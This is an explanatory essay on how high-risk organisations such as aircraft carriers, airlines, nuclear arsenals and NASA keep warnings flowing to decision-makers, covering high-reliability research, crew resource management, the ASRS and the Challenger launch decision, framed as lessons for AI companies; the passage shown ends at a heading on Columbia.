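# Red teams, dissent channels and independent audit: how high-risk organisations stay correctable, and what AI companies can take from them

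## What makes an organisation correctable

Researchers who study organisational safety ask how organisations in aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power, chemical production and the armed forces run dangerous technology without serious accidents, and why they sometimes fail. The same questions now arise at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the older fields, investigators keep finding that before a disaster somebody inside the organisation knew about the fault, or knew enough to worry. Engineers argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, and others asked for images of Columbia's wing while its crew was still in orbit. In 1978 the sociologist Barry Turner called this pattern incubation, in which small failures accumulate unnoticed because of an organisation's blind spots until they combine. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*,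 Roberts lists that idea among the starting points of the research she helped to found.

Hindsight makes these cases look clearer than they were. Investigators search the files after a crash and find the worried memo, but nobody searches them after an uneventful flight, when there may be worried memos too. The pattern suggests that people often had usable evidence and responded to it badly, though it doesn't prove that managers should act on every alarm. Here, an organisation is correctable if its decision-makers change course when good evidence shows they are wrong, before harm forces them to.

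### Five links

A warning does good only if five steps succeed in turn: someone notices the fault, that person speaks up, the warning reaches whoever decides, the decider weighs it fairly, and the decision changes. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did, a sound warning has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting all the way through, and the organisation loses about four in ten sound warnings even though each step usually works.

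One bad link does far more damage. If four links each work 90% of the time and the fifth works 20% of the time, only 13% of warnings get through. Perfecting one of the good links would raise that to about 15%, while improving the bad one to 40% would double it to about 26%. The links also affect each other, which this calculation leaves out. An engineer who expects to be ignored stops writing memos, and after a while may stop looking for problems.

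Normalisation of deviance and organisational silence can both break the chain. In normalisation of deviance, people come to accept a repeated departure from the rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. They stop noticing the anomaly, and they weigh its risk wrongly because they count every past escape as evidence of safety. Organisational silence occurs when members have relevant concerns but do not voice them. Daniel Little, in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), calls it "a pre-catastrophe situation" when middle managers feel discouraged from passing on the signals they see.

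Most of the remedies work on only one or two links. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, system or belief in order to find its faults. It helps people notice problems when the target is a system, but helps with the later step of weighing when the target is a decision. A devil's advocate, a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing view whatever they believe, also helps with weighing. A dissent channel is a formal route by which a member can put a disagreement on record and have it answered above their own manager, so it helps with speaking and being heard. Peer reviewers, who do the same kind of work elsewhere, notice what insiders have grown used to, and insiders find the reviewers' judgement harder to dismiss.

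An audit checks claims or practices against a stated standard and records the finding. Auditors catch departures from the standard but can easily miss a danger that its drafters didn't foresee. Outside investigators usually arrive after a warning has failed and the harm is done, but they can establish the step at which the warning failed, and publishing their findings makes it harder for the organisation to refuse to change again. Any of these checks counts as independent review only if the people doing it neither report to nor depend on those responsible for the work.

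None of this gives the person with the warning any control over the final link. That requires someone outside the project's management to have a veto. One example is a technical authority, an engineering line separate from that management that owns the safety requirements and must approve any exception.

### High-reliability research

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to run hazardous, complex operations with far fewer serious accidents than their opportunities for failure would suggest. These became known as high-reliability organisations. The researchers studied the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them.

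The carriers were the oddest of the three because they replace nearly the whole crew every forty months or so, and half the officers every year, yet still land jets on a short, wet deck among live bombs. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, serve for years and keep aircraft miles apart. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) expected to find everyone on a carrier following orders by the book, but found that the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to halt operations immediately, without asking permission, if he sees danger. Superiors may criticise his judgement later, but they do not penalise him for a wrong call, and they often congratulate him in public for a right one.

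This shortens the chain drastically, because the person who notices the problem also decides and has nobody to persuade. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this depends on the sailor being able to decide in only one direction, towards a state that is almost always safe. Breaking off a landing at a busy airport is less reliably safe. Leveson and colleagues cite near misses in which a pilot did the right thing locally but came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Front-line authority to stop works well where stopping is safe and the person on the spot doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere.

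The carriers also relied on many people checking the same work. Four engines control the wires that catch a landing aircraft, and separate teams in separate compartments set each engine by hand for that aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people elsewhere on the ship listen to the settings and react to anything out of place. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced chiefs estimated that the whole fleet had six or seven serious errors in twenty years. Nobody documents the errors that crews catch in time, so no one can tell from the record how often the cross-checks prevented an accident.

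Rochlin and colleagues thought the Navy was vulnerable to pressure. On one carrier they followed, a budget cut shortened the training period by two weeks, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, which visibly raised the risks. They described a "can-do" service that was reluctant to admit it was not ready until the danger was already serious. Sailors could stop a landing, but they could not so easily stop a deployment.

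Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the research into five principles, most of which support one link or another. Preoccupation with failure means treating small anomalies and near misses as evidence about the whole system, which helps with noticing. Reluctance to simplify means not assuming that an odd event is a familiar, harmless one, which helps with weighing the warning. NASA's managers made that assumption about the foam that struck Columbia. Sensitivity to operations keeps managers close enough to the work to hear about trouble. Deference to expertise moves the decision to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. Commitment to resilience means keeping the slack, backups and skills to contain trouble once every warning has failed.

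According to AusIMM's *Applying high reliability organisational principles in the resources industry*, a commentary for mining companies, Weick and Sutcliffe set out a theory and did not empirically study any particular organisation. Little objects that the principles are largely habits of mind and omit things other writers put first, such as a safety executive who has real power and sits outside the production line, and a commitment to safety at the top that can survive cost and profit pressure. A manager who is alert to weak signals may still have good commercial reasons to dislike them.

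### Normal accidents, and Sagan's test

The Berkeley group was answering the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote. Perrow argued that some technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. Some are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to another before anyone can step in. Where a technology has both properties, he held, accidents are "normal", meaning that they will happen sooner or later however well people behave. In a later exchange, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) records him repeating that such accidents are inevitable whether or not people follow high-reliability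 practices.

If Charles Perrow is right, there is a limit to how correctable an organisation can be. In a system with interactive complexity, nobody notices the fault because it exists only in a combination that no one imagined. Tight coupling makes the accident unfold too quickly for anyone to act on a warning.

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling raise risk but reject Perrow's way of sorting industries by them. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner of his chart, though airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in the safest corner, though it includes oil refineries and chemical plants with poor safety records. He conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some placements from accident rates, which would make the argument circular. The critics also fault the Berkeley researchers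 for citing air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that works, when engineers had deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and ample space between aircraft. Coupling is therefore partly a design choice, and adding slack gives a warning more time to get through.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against each other on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal was a hard case for Perrow's theory because the armed forces gave nuclear safety great weight, built in many layers of backup, trained and disciplined their people intensively, and had an apparently excellent safety record. Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found what his publisher, Princeton University Press, calls a hidden history of close calls. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes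 one from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An Atlas missile was ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California when American forces went on higher alert. The Air Force armed other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads, then fired the test missile on schedule at the height of the crisis. A Soviet observer could have mistaken the launch for the start of a war.

In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan gave three reasons why such failures happen. Extra safety devices in a complex organisation often create hidden ways for several of them to fail together. Tight coupling spreads failures quickly. And members' parochial interests limit what they learn from accidents and near-accidents. The third reason matters most for correctability, because people who would be blamed for a near miss have reasons to understate it even when they know what happened.

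Leveson and colleagues doubt that Sagan settled the argument, because a reader can take the same episodes as proof of how lucky everyone was or of how well the defences held. Telling the two apart requires looking at how each accident was averted. An episode supports the high-reliability side if a barrier designed for the purpose stopped the sequence, and Perrow if lucky timing or one officer's common sense did. Sagan thought the second kind worryingly common, yet he ended by granting that the military had done its job "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". His evidence is stronger against complacency than for the claim that the safeguards did nothing.

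### What the studies can show

The standard complaint against high-reliability research is that it selects on the dependent variable. The researchers chose organisations with good records and credited those records to the practices they saw there, without checking whether organisations with bad records did the same things. Leveson and colleagues add that the chosen sites had advantages most organisations lack. Their technology was stable and well understood. For air traffic controllers and firefighters, safety is the job. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. Hardly any of these advantages apply to a frontier AI company, where the product changes every few months and competitors help to set the pace.

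The defenders have a partial reply. Bourrier (2011) writes that the Berkeley group fixed a set of characteristics at the outset and chose sites to match, and that later applying the label to any risky organisation is "a corruption of the original meaning". Rochlin's published criteria, which Roberts reproduces, mostly describe demands that an organisation could face and still fail. It must stay safe to be allowed to operate, it must also perform at a high level, it cannot easily trade one for the other, and it cannot learn by trial and error because it may not get another try after its first error.

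That weakens the complaint but does not remove it. Roberts says that the project began with organisations that were prone to fail but had not, and that most high-reliability research still chooses its cases by their outcomes. The original studies do show that some organisations of a kind theorists had said would fail spectacularly ran for years without doing so. They cannot show which practices prevented failure, or whether those practices would work elsewhere. Perrow's evidence has the opposite flaw, because he began with accidents.

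### Why several checks may be worth little more than one

The two schools disagree most sharply about redundancy, which means having a second person or device in case the first fails. The Berkeley researchers saw it everywhere on the carriers and thought it essential. Perrow and Sagan thought it often gave a false sense of safety. The value of redundancy depends largely on whether several supposedly separate checks can fail for one shared reason, which is called common-cause failure.

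Sagan's book gives the example of a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. Its crew's mission was to monitor the early-warning radar there so that commanders could tell a Soviet strike on the radar from a breakdown. If the bomber had crashed on the base and its bombs had detonated, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

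Reliability engineers have a simple way of putting numbers on the problem, the beta-factor model. Suppose *n* reviewers examine the same work, and each misses a given fault with probability *q*. A share *b* of those misses (the "beta") comes from a cause that blinds all the reviewers at once; the rest are each reviewer's own. The chance that every one of them misses the fault is then about

*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)ⁿ

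Take three reviewers who each miss the fault one time in five. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now let a quarter of the misses have a common cause. That cause alone blinds all three 5% of the time, and their separate lapses coincide another 0.3% of the time. The total is about 5.3%, nearly seven times the figure for independent reviewers. Other values follow the same pattern:

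| Reviewers | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.25 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The first term of the formula does not contain *n*, so adding reviewers does not reduce it. If reviewers share a quarter of their misses, a fourth and fifth reviewer add almost nothing. Two reviewers who share a tenth of their misses catch slightly more than three who share a quarter.

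The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause blinds every reviewer, when in practice it might blind two out of three. Analysts of American nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed related models, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, and estimate the parameters from records of equipment failure. There are no comparable records for human reviewers, so the values of *b* in the table are illustrations. A high *b* can come from reviewers reading the same summary, having the same training, or depending on the same manager for their next contract. Turner thought the problem went deeper. In a line that Roberts quotes, which Turner admitted was a caricature, he suggested that people in an organisation can work together only because those in charge have settled on the same things to ignore.

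Sagan went further than the formula in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the attacks of September 2001. He argued that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, since each new guard is also another insider who might steal. The second is social shirking, where everyone assumes that a colleague will deal with a problem. The third is overcompensation, where people take bigger risks because they trust the backup. Leveson and colleagues see something like overcompensation in the Challenger launch, where managers were more willing to launch because they believed a second seal would back up the first, and the two seals then failed together.

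*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests the three ideas in a simulation of a guarded site. Common-mode error could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that worse, but overcompensation did not cause the backfire. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The beta-factor arithmetic tends to support Bunn on shirking. With *b* at 0.25, three reviewers would do worse than one only if shirking raised each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to about 54%. Extra reviewers are more likely to waste effort and create false confidence than to do outright harm.

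The same limit applies to warnings. Suppose two people could independently notice a fault and warn the same decision-maker, with the earlier 90% chance for each step. The second person raises the chance of a changed decision from 59% to 70%. A hundred more would not raise it above 73%, because every warning depends on the same decision-maker to hear it, weigh it and act.

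## Airline crews who challenge the captain and report their own errors

Two crashes in the late 1970s persuaded airlines that crew members found it hard to warn the captain, the cockpit's one decision-maker, even when sitting within arm's reach. Airlines began training crews to challenge captains and captains to listen. By then, American pilots could also report their own mistakes to people who could not punish them.

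### Tenerife and Portland

On 27 March 1977 a bomb at Las Palmas airport in the Canary Islands diverted much of its traffic to Tenerife, where parked aircraft blocked the taxiway. When Las Palmas reopened, two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, had to taxi along the runway in cloud so thick that the controllers could see neither of them. The KLM captain turned round at the far end and began his take-off while the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history.

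The US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* reproduces the cockpit recordings. The KLM co-pilot corrected his captain once, telling him to wait because they had no clearance from air traffic control, and the captain told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route to fly after take-off, which is not permission to take off. The captain opened the throttles while the co-pilot was still reading the route back, and this time the co-pilot did not object. He ended his message with "we're now at takeoff", and the controller took him to mean that they were waiting in position.

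The controller told KLM to stand by just as the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway, and the two transmissions interfered with each other. A few seconds later, the KLM flight engineer heard the Pan Am crew promise to report when they were clear. "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" he asked. The captain answered with an emphatic yes, and neither of the other two crew members said any more. The KLM aircraft hit the Pan Am aircraft about thirteen seconds later.

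The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), from Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, lists the KLM captain's decisions, including his reply to the flight engineer, first among the causes. He was KLM's chief flying instructor, according to the catalogue entry for Spain's *Final Report Collision between B747 KLM and B747 PAN AM* (1978). The investigators thought his "great prestige" had perhaps made it hard for the other two crew members to imagine him making such a mistake. They could only infer this, because everyone on the KLM aircraft died. They also pointed to a Dutch law, then a few months old, under which captains could be prosecuted for exceeding the limit on duty hours. The captain was close to that limit, which gave him a reason to hurry, although the rule was meant to keep crews rested.

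On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people aboard, was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a thump and an indicator failed to light. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The plane then ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

*United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructs the hour the aircraft spent circling. It began with 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, enough for almost exactly an hour. The crew talked about fuel repeatedly. The first officer asked about it twice in quick succession and was told they had 5,000 pounds. When the captain proposed another fifteen minutes,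 the flight engineer replied that this would "really run us low on fuel here". Later the engineer reported about 3,000 pounds "and that's it", and the captain responded with instructions about the fuel pumps in case the gear collapsed on landing. The captain then gave the 3,000-pound figure to the controllers himself. Some minutes later, the first officer told him that they were about to lose an engine, and the captain asked why.

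The captain knew that 3,000 pounds of fuel remained, but nobody told him how long it would last. At 220 pounds a minute, they had less than fourteen minutes, and the aircraft was heading away from the airport. The NTSB found that the first officer expressed no direct view until an engine had failed. It put most of the blame on the captain, who had failed to watch the fuel or respond to what his crew told him. It also faulted the other two, who had either not grasped how serious the situation was or not made it clear to him. It asked the FAA to have airlines teach captains participative management and teach the rest of the cockpit crew to be assertive.

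### Teaching crews to challenge

*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, traces crew resource management (CRM) training, originally called cockpit resource management, to a workshop NASA held in 1979. NASA's researchers reported that the human errors in most of the air crashes they had studied were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. The training was based on the idea that the other people in the cockpit are a resource, and that a captain who doesn't use them is flying badly.

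United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. It borrowed heavily from a corporate management course and had pilots diagnose their own leadership styles. Many of the early courses used games with no connection to flying, such as ranking the supplies needed to survive on the Moon. Some pilots called the training "charm school". Later courses dealt more with flying, and covered how to brief a crew, keep track of what the aircraft is doing, make decisions under stress and break a chain of errors. In the 1990s airlines began to build the training into simulator sessions and checklists and to include cabin crew and dispatchers. By 1993 the FAA was advising airlines to provide an introductory course, regular simulator practice with video feedback, and reinforcement from instructors and managers in everyday flying.

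Instructors commonly teach speaking up as a series of steps. A crew member starts with a question or a hint, then states the danger outright, then proposes a specific action. If the captain still does not respond and the aircraft is in immediate danger, the other pilot takes the controls. On United 173, the first officer's questions never went past the first step, and the flight engineer's remark about running low was roughly the second. Something like "we have fourteen minutes of fuel and need to turn in now" would have been the third. The steps save a junior pilot from working out, under stress, how blunt to be, but they take time. The Portland crew had most of an hour, while the KLM flight engineer had thirteen seconds and had already used the first step.

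Airlines also make it part of one pilot's job to challenge the other. One pilot flies while the other monitors, cross-checking the instruments and calling out anything that departs from the plan. Pilots usually swap these roles from one flight to the next, but the captain stays in command in both, so a first officer has to monitor the captain's decisions even when the first officer is flying. The industry used to call the monitoring role "pilot not flying" but now calls it "pilot monitoring", which describes what the person has to do.

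### What 37 accidents had in common

*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (NTSB, 1994) reviews the 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 that the board investigated in depth and for which it named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. United 173 was one of them.

The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, against about half of ordinary flights. Some of the excess has ordinary explanations, since captains often take the controls in bad weather, and on most airliners only the captain's seat has the lever that steers on the ground. The NTSB therefore set aside 22 accidents in which such factors might have mattered. The captain was still flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains and first officers had been equally likely to be flying, the captain would have been flying in 13 or more of those 15 only about four times in a thousand.

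The obvious interpretation of this imbalance is that captains correct first officers more readily than first officers correct captains. But part of the problem may be that a captain at the controls has less attention to spare. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying than when they were monitoring. It declined to draw a conclusion from the imbalance.

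Its evidence on monitoring is more direct. The investigators counted 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to catch or challenge another crew member's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). In 53 of the 70 cases, the unchallenged error was one that the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident.

Crews were worst at challenging poor tactical decisions, which made up 22% of the original errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones. Most of those were failures to act, such as not breaking off an unstable approach. A first officer can point to a switch the captain has set wrongly, but when the captain continues with a bad approach, there is no particular moment at which to object, and the first officer can always give him a few more seconds to correct it.

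Unfamiliarity may have made this harder. Of the 15 accidents with relevant records, 11 happened on the first day the captain and first officer flew together. At the two airlines that supplied comparable figures, only about 7% and 30% of crew days were first days. The sample is tiny, but an earlier NASA simulator experiment also found that crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors.

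The study has two large limitations. The investigators could not tell whether a monitoring pilot had missed an error or had seen it and kept quiet, and assertiveness training helps only in the second case. The NTSB also started from accidents, as Perrow did, so the 84% figure does not mean that monitoring usually fails.

### Does the training work?

Evaluators usually sort the evidence on CRM into Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels: whether people liked the course, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets the result it wanted, which here means fewer accidents. The evidence is good at the lower levels but poor on whether CRM reduces accidents.

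*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues) reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training and found that pilots generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour as intended. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues) pooled the 16 evaluations that met its criteria. Participants rated the training about 4 out of 5, and it had large effects on them.

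Crews can coordinate well while an examiner is watching, so a test is weak evidence of how they behave on ordinary flights. Helmreich and colleagues therefore put more weight on audits, in which observers ride along on those flights and nothing they see counts against the pilots. The audits found the desired changes where the training included full simulator flights and regular refreshers. But when the same researchers surveyed pilots several years after their first course, support for the basic ideas had slipped, even among those who had taken refreshers. Every airline also had a few pilots who rejected the ideas entirely. Their colleagues and managers knew who they were, and remedial training did little for them. The programme began as a response to overbearing captains, so some of the people who most need the training may be those it does not reach.

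The American courses also worked poorly in other countries. Helmreich and colleagues warn that telling a first officer to be more assertive may achieve nothing in countries where juniors hesitate to question a superior for fear of showing disrespect.

Evidence about accidents is much thinner. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) examined the US Navy's version, using 51,570 answers to a survey question about whether the programme was helping, an attitude questionnaire given to 553 aviators, 172 responses to a knowledge test, and accident rates from 1997 to 2007. Aviators thought the training useful, had positive attitudes towards its ideas and generally knew the material, but the researchers found no good evidence that the training was affecting the accident rate. They had no untrained group for comparison, because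 the Navy trains every aviator and they thought it would be unethical to withhold the training from some squadrons. Of two earlier studies of naval aviation, one reported fewer accidents due to aircrew error and the other reported no effect. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 further accounts from aviation, medicine and other fields, and concluded that the true impact was still unknown.

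Helmreich and colleagues doubt that accident rates could ever show whether the training works, because accidents are so rare and the courses vary so much. Suppose that training prevented 30% of accidents like the 37 the NTSB counted and that nothing else changed, including the amount of flying. The next thirteen years would then bring about 26 of them. But if the training did nothing, chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in ten. So even a 30% reduction would remain in doubt after thirteen years of data from every large American airline.

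Other things that affect safety also changed as airlines introduced crew resource management (CRM) courses. The NTSB reports that passenger deaths per million boardings fell from 0.42 in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88. This decline is hard to credit to CRM, because the rate was already falling when hardly any American airline had a course. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance helped to cause about 30% of them, and in roughly 15 of those accidents the pilots had not used CRM principles correctly. The problem therefore continued after the first courses, but these figures don't measure how many accidents the courses prevented.

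The training changes how crews behave, at least while airlines keep reinforcing it. It has probably prevented some accidents too, since unchallenged errors contributed to so many past ones, but nobody has measured how many it has prevented.

### Why pilots confess to NASA

A crew that catches its own mistake has learned something that other crews need to know. On 1 December 1974 the pilots of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on their way into Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

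The FAA wanted to collect reports of such near misses, but it was a poor choice to receive them because it enforces the rules and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. A pilot who reported flying at the wrong altitude would be giving the agency evidence of a violation. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to design and run the reporting system, and agreed to pay for it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Anyone involved in a flight can file a report, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

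A safety analyst at the ASRS reads each report and removes anything that could identify the reporter, while keeping the details of what happened. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that has the reporter's name on it and returns it to them as proof of filing.

Under the FAA's advisory circular AC 00-46F, the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot can prove they filed a report within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or conduct showing that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent. A separate regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still open a case if a controller has independently seen the aircraft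 stray.

Safety specialists call the principle behind these terms just culture. It means that an organisation does not punish people for honest mistakes but does punish recklessness and deliberate violations. A former vice-president of Air Traffic Services, writing for GAJSC (2025), a US safety committee for private flying, recalls that just culture encouraged controllers and technicians to admit unintentional errors without fearing for their performance reviews. This is a manager's account, and the staff might remember it differently. The FAA gives up some penalties and in return learns of mistakes, most of which it would never have detected.

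When a report describes a fixable hazard, such as a confusing chart or a badly marked runway, the ASRS sends an alert to an organisation with authority over it. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, a little over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, 13 of which concerned airports. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of reports with the names removed.

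The ASRS cannot make anybody act on an alert, because the independence that leads pilots to trust it also leaves it without authority over airports, airlines or manufacturers. Of the five links, it does a lot to help people speak up and to get their warnings to the right people, but very little to affect what happens next. NASA still credits the reports with a part in several reforms, including the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical stages of flight and the change to "pilot monitoring", but says nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

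### What the reports cannot count

The number of reports, 10,000 a month, depends on both how often errors happen and how often people report them, and the total doesn't separate the two, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. If pilots report one altitude error in ten this year and one in five next year, reports of those errors will double even if the number of errors stays the same. The total also leaves out errors that crews never noticed. Immunity skews it further, because pilots have the strongest reason to file when they think they may have broken a rule.

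The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a smaller programme that collects voluntary reports from its member companies. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation offered several possible explanations, including better weather, safer flying and people reporting less. Safer flying and reduced reporting call for opposite responses, but the count alone can't show which one caused the drop.

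The reports are much better at showing how things go wrong. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues used them in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* to study lapses in monitoring, the failure that the NTSB had found in 84% of the accidents it studied. Recently NASA has also looked at what crews do right. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2025) describes using large language models to search the reports for examples of people coping well with trouble, with plans to extend the search to every category of incident in the database. Accident investigators rarely get to study a challenge that worked. Reports from flights that landed safely are one of the few sources of such cases, but they include only the episodes that somebody thought worth writing up.

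## NASA's formal right to dissent, from Challenger to Starliner

Engineers with doubts about the space shuttle had far longer to make their case than the KLM flight engineer at Tenerife, an evening in 1986 and two weeks in 2003, but they also failed. After the Challenger and Columbia accidents killed fourteen astronauts, NASA gave engineers outside its projects a veto over safety risks and gave its staff a written procedure for contesting a decision up to the agency's head. Both came under strain in 2024, when NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should fly home in a Boeing capsule with unreliable thrusters.

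### The night before Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had found heat damage to the rings after several flights. The worst damage followed the coldest launch up to then, in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C) and gas blew past the first ring of a pair. Bench tests later that year suggested that cold rubber was too slow to spring back into place. Engineers squeezed a piece of O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart, as happens in a joint at ignition. A real joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. In the test, the rubber took 2.4 seconds to regain contact at 75°F, and at 50°F it had not done so after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

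In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned the company's management in a memo that a failed booster joint could kill a crew. The forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986 put the joints' O-rings below 30°F (−1°C). The evening before, Thiokol's engineers in Utah explained their concerns by telephone to managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous flight.

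Marshall's managers objected that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause, and that no existing launch rule mentioned 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against it. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague went through the evidence again in front of their managers, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to launch, without asking the engineers to vote.

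Lund later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that he and his colleagues had slipped into trying to prove that the booster would fail, and could not prove it. Before earlier launches, Thiokol had needed to satisfy NASA that the booster would work. The data were too thin to prove either claim, so shifting the burden of proof largely determined the decision.

Thiokol had the data for a better argument. In that evening's discussion, participants compared only the flights with damaged rings, some of which had taken off on warm days. The commission also included the undamaged flights, and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance of all four coldest launches being among the seven with damage. But the commission knew what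 to look for, and the engineers had only an afternoon to prepare their charts.

Marshall's managers did not tell the senior officials who gave final permission to launch that Thiokol had first advised against it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the call ended, but his objections did not reach those officials either. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

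### Culture or power?

After years of archival research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the participants in the teleconference had followed their usual rules, and that the managers had not knowingly gambled to keep to their schedule. Whenever the O-rings had come back scorched from earlier flights, the same group of engineers and managers had analysed the damage, judged that enough margin remained, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for this process. Under the group's rules, a technical objection also had to be supported by numbers. Boisjoly believed that colder was worse but could not say how much worse, so his case failed by a standard that he and his colleagues had applied for years.

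Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. Thiokol's executives had the rank to overrule their engineers, and did so when an important customer expressed displeasure. In a 2009 memoir, McDonald likewise insisted that the evening broke with normal practice, because NASA had never before pressed a contractor to prove that its hardware would fail.

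Vaughan's account is strongest on the years before 1985, when engineers as well as managers kept recommending launches with a seal that did not behave as designed. It is weaker on the last six months before the accident. By July 1985 Boisjoly had plainly stopped regarding the damage as normal, but he could not make the managers act on that. If Vaughan is right, NASA needed reviewers who had taken no part in the earlier decisions to accept the damage, whereas Perrow's explanation implies that it needed to give the engineers some power. NASA tried to do both only after a second accident.

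### Columbia's missing pictures

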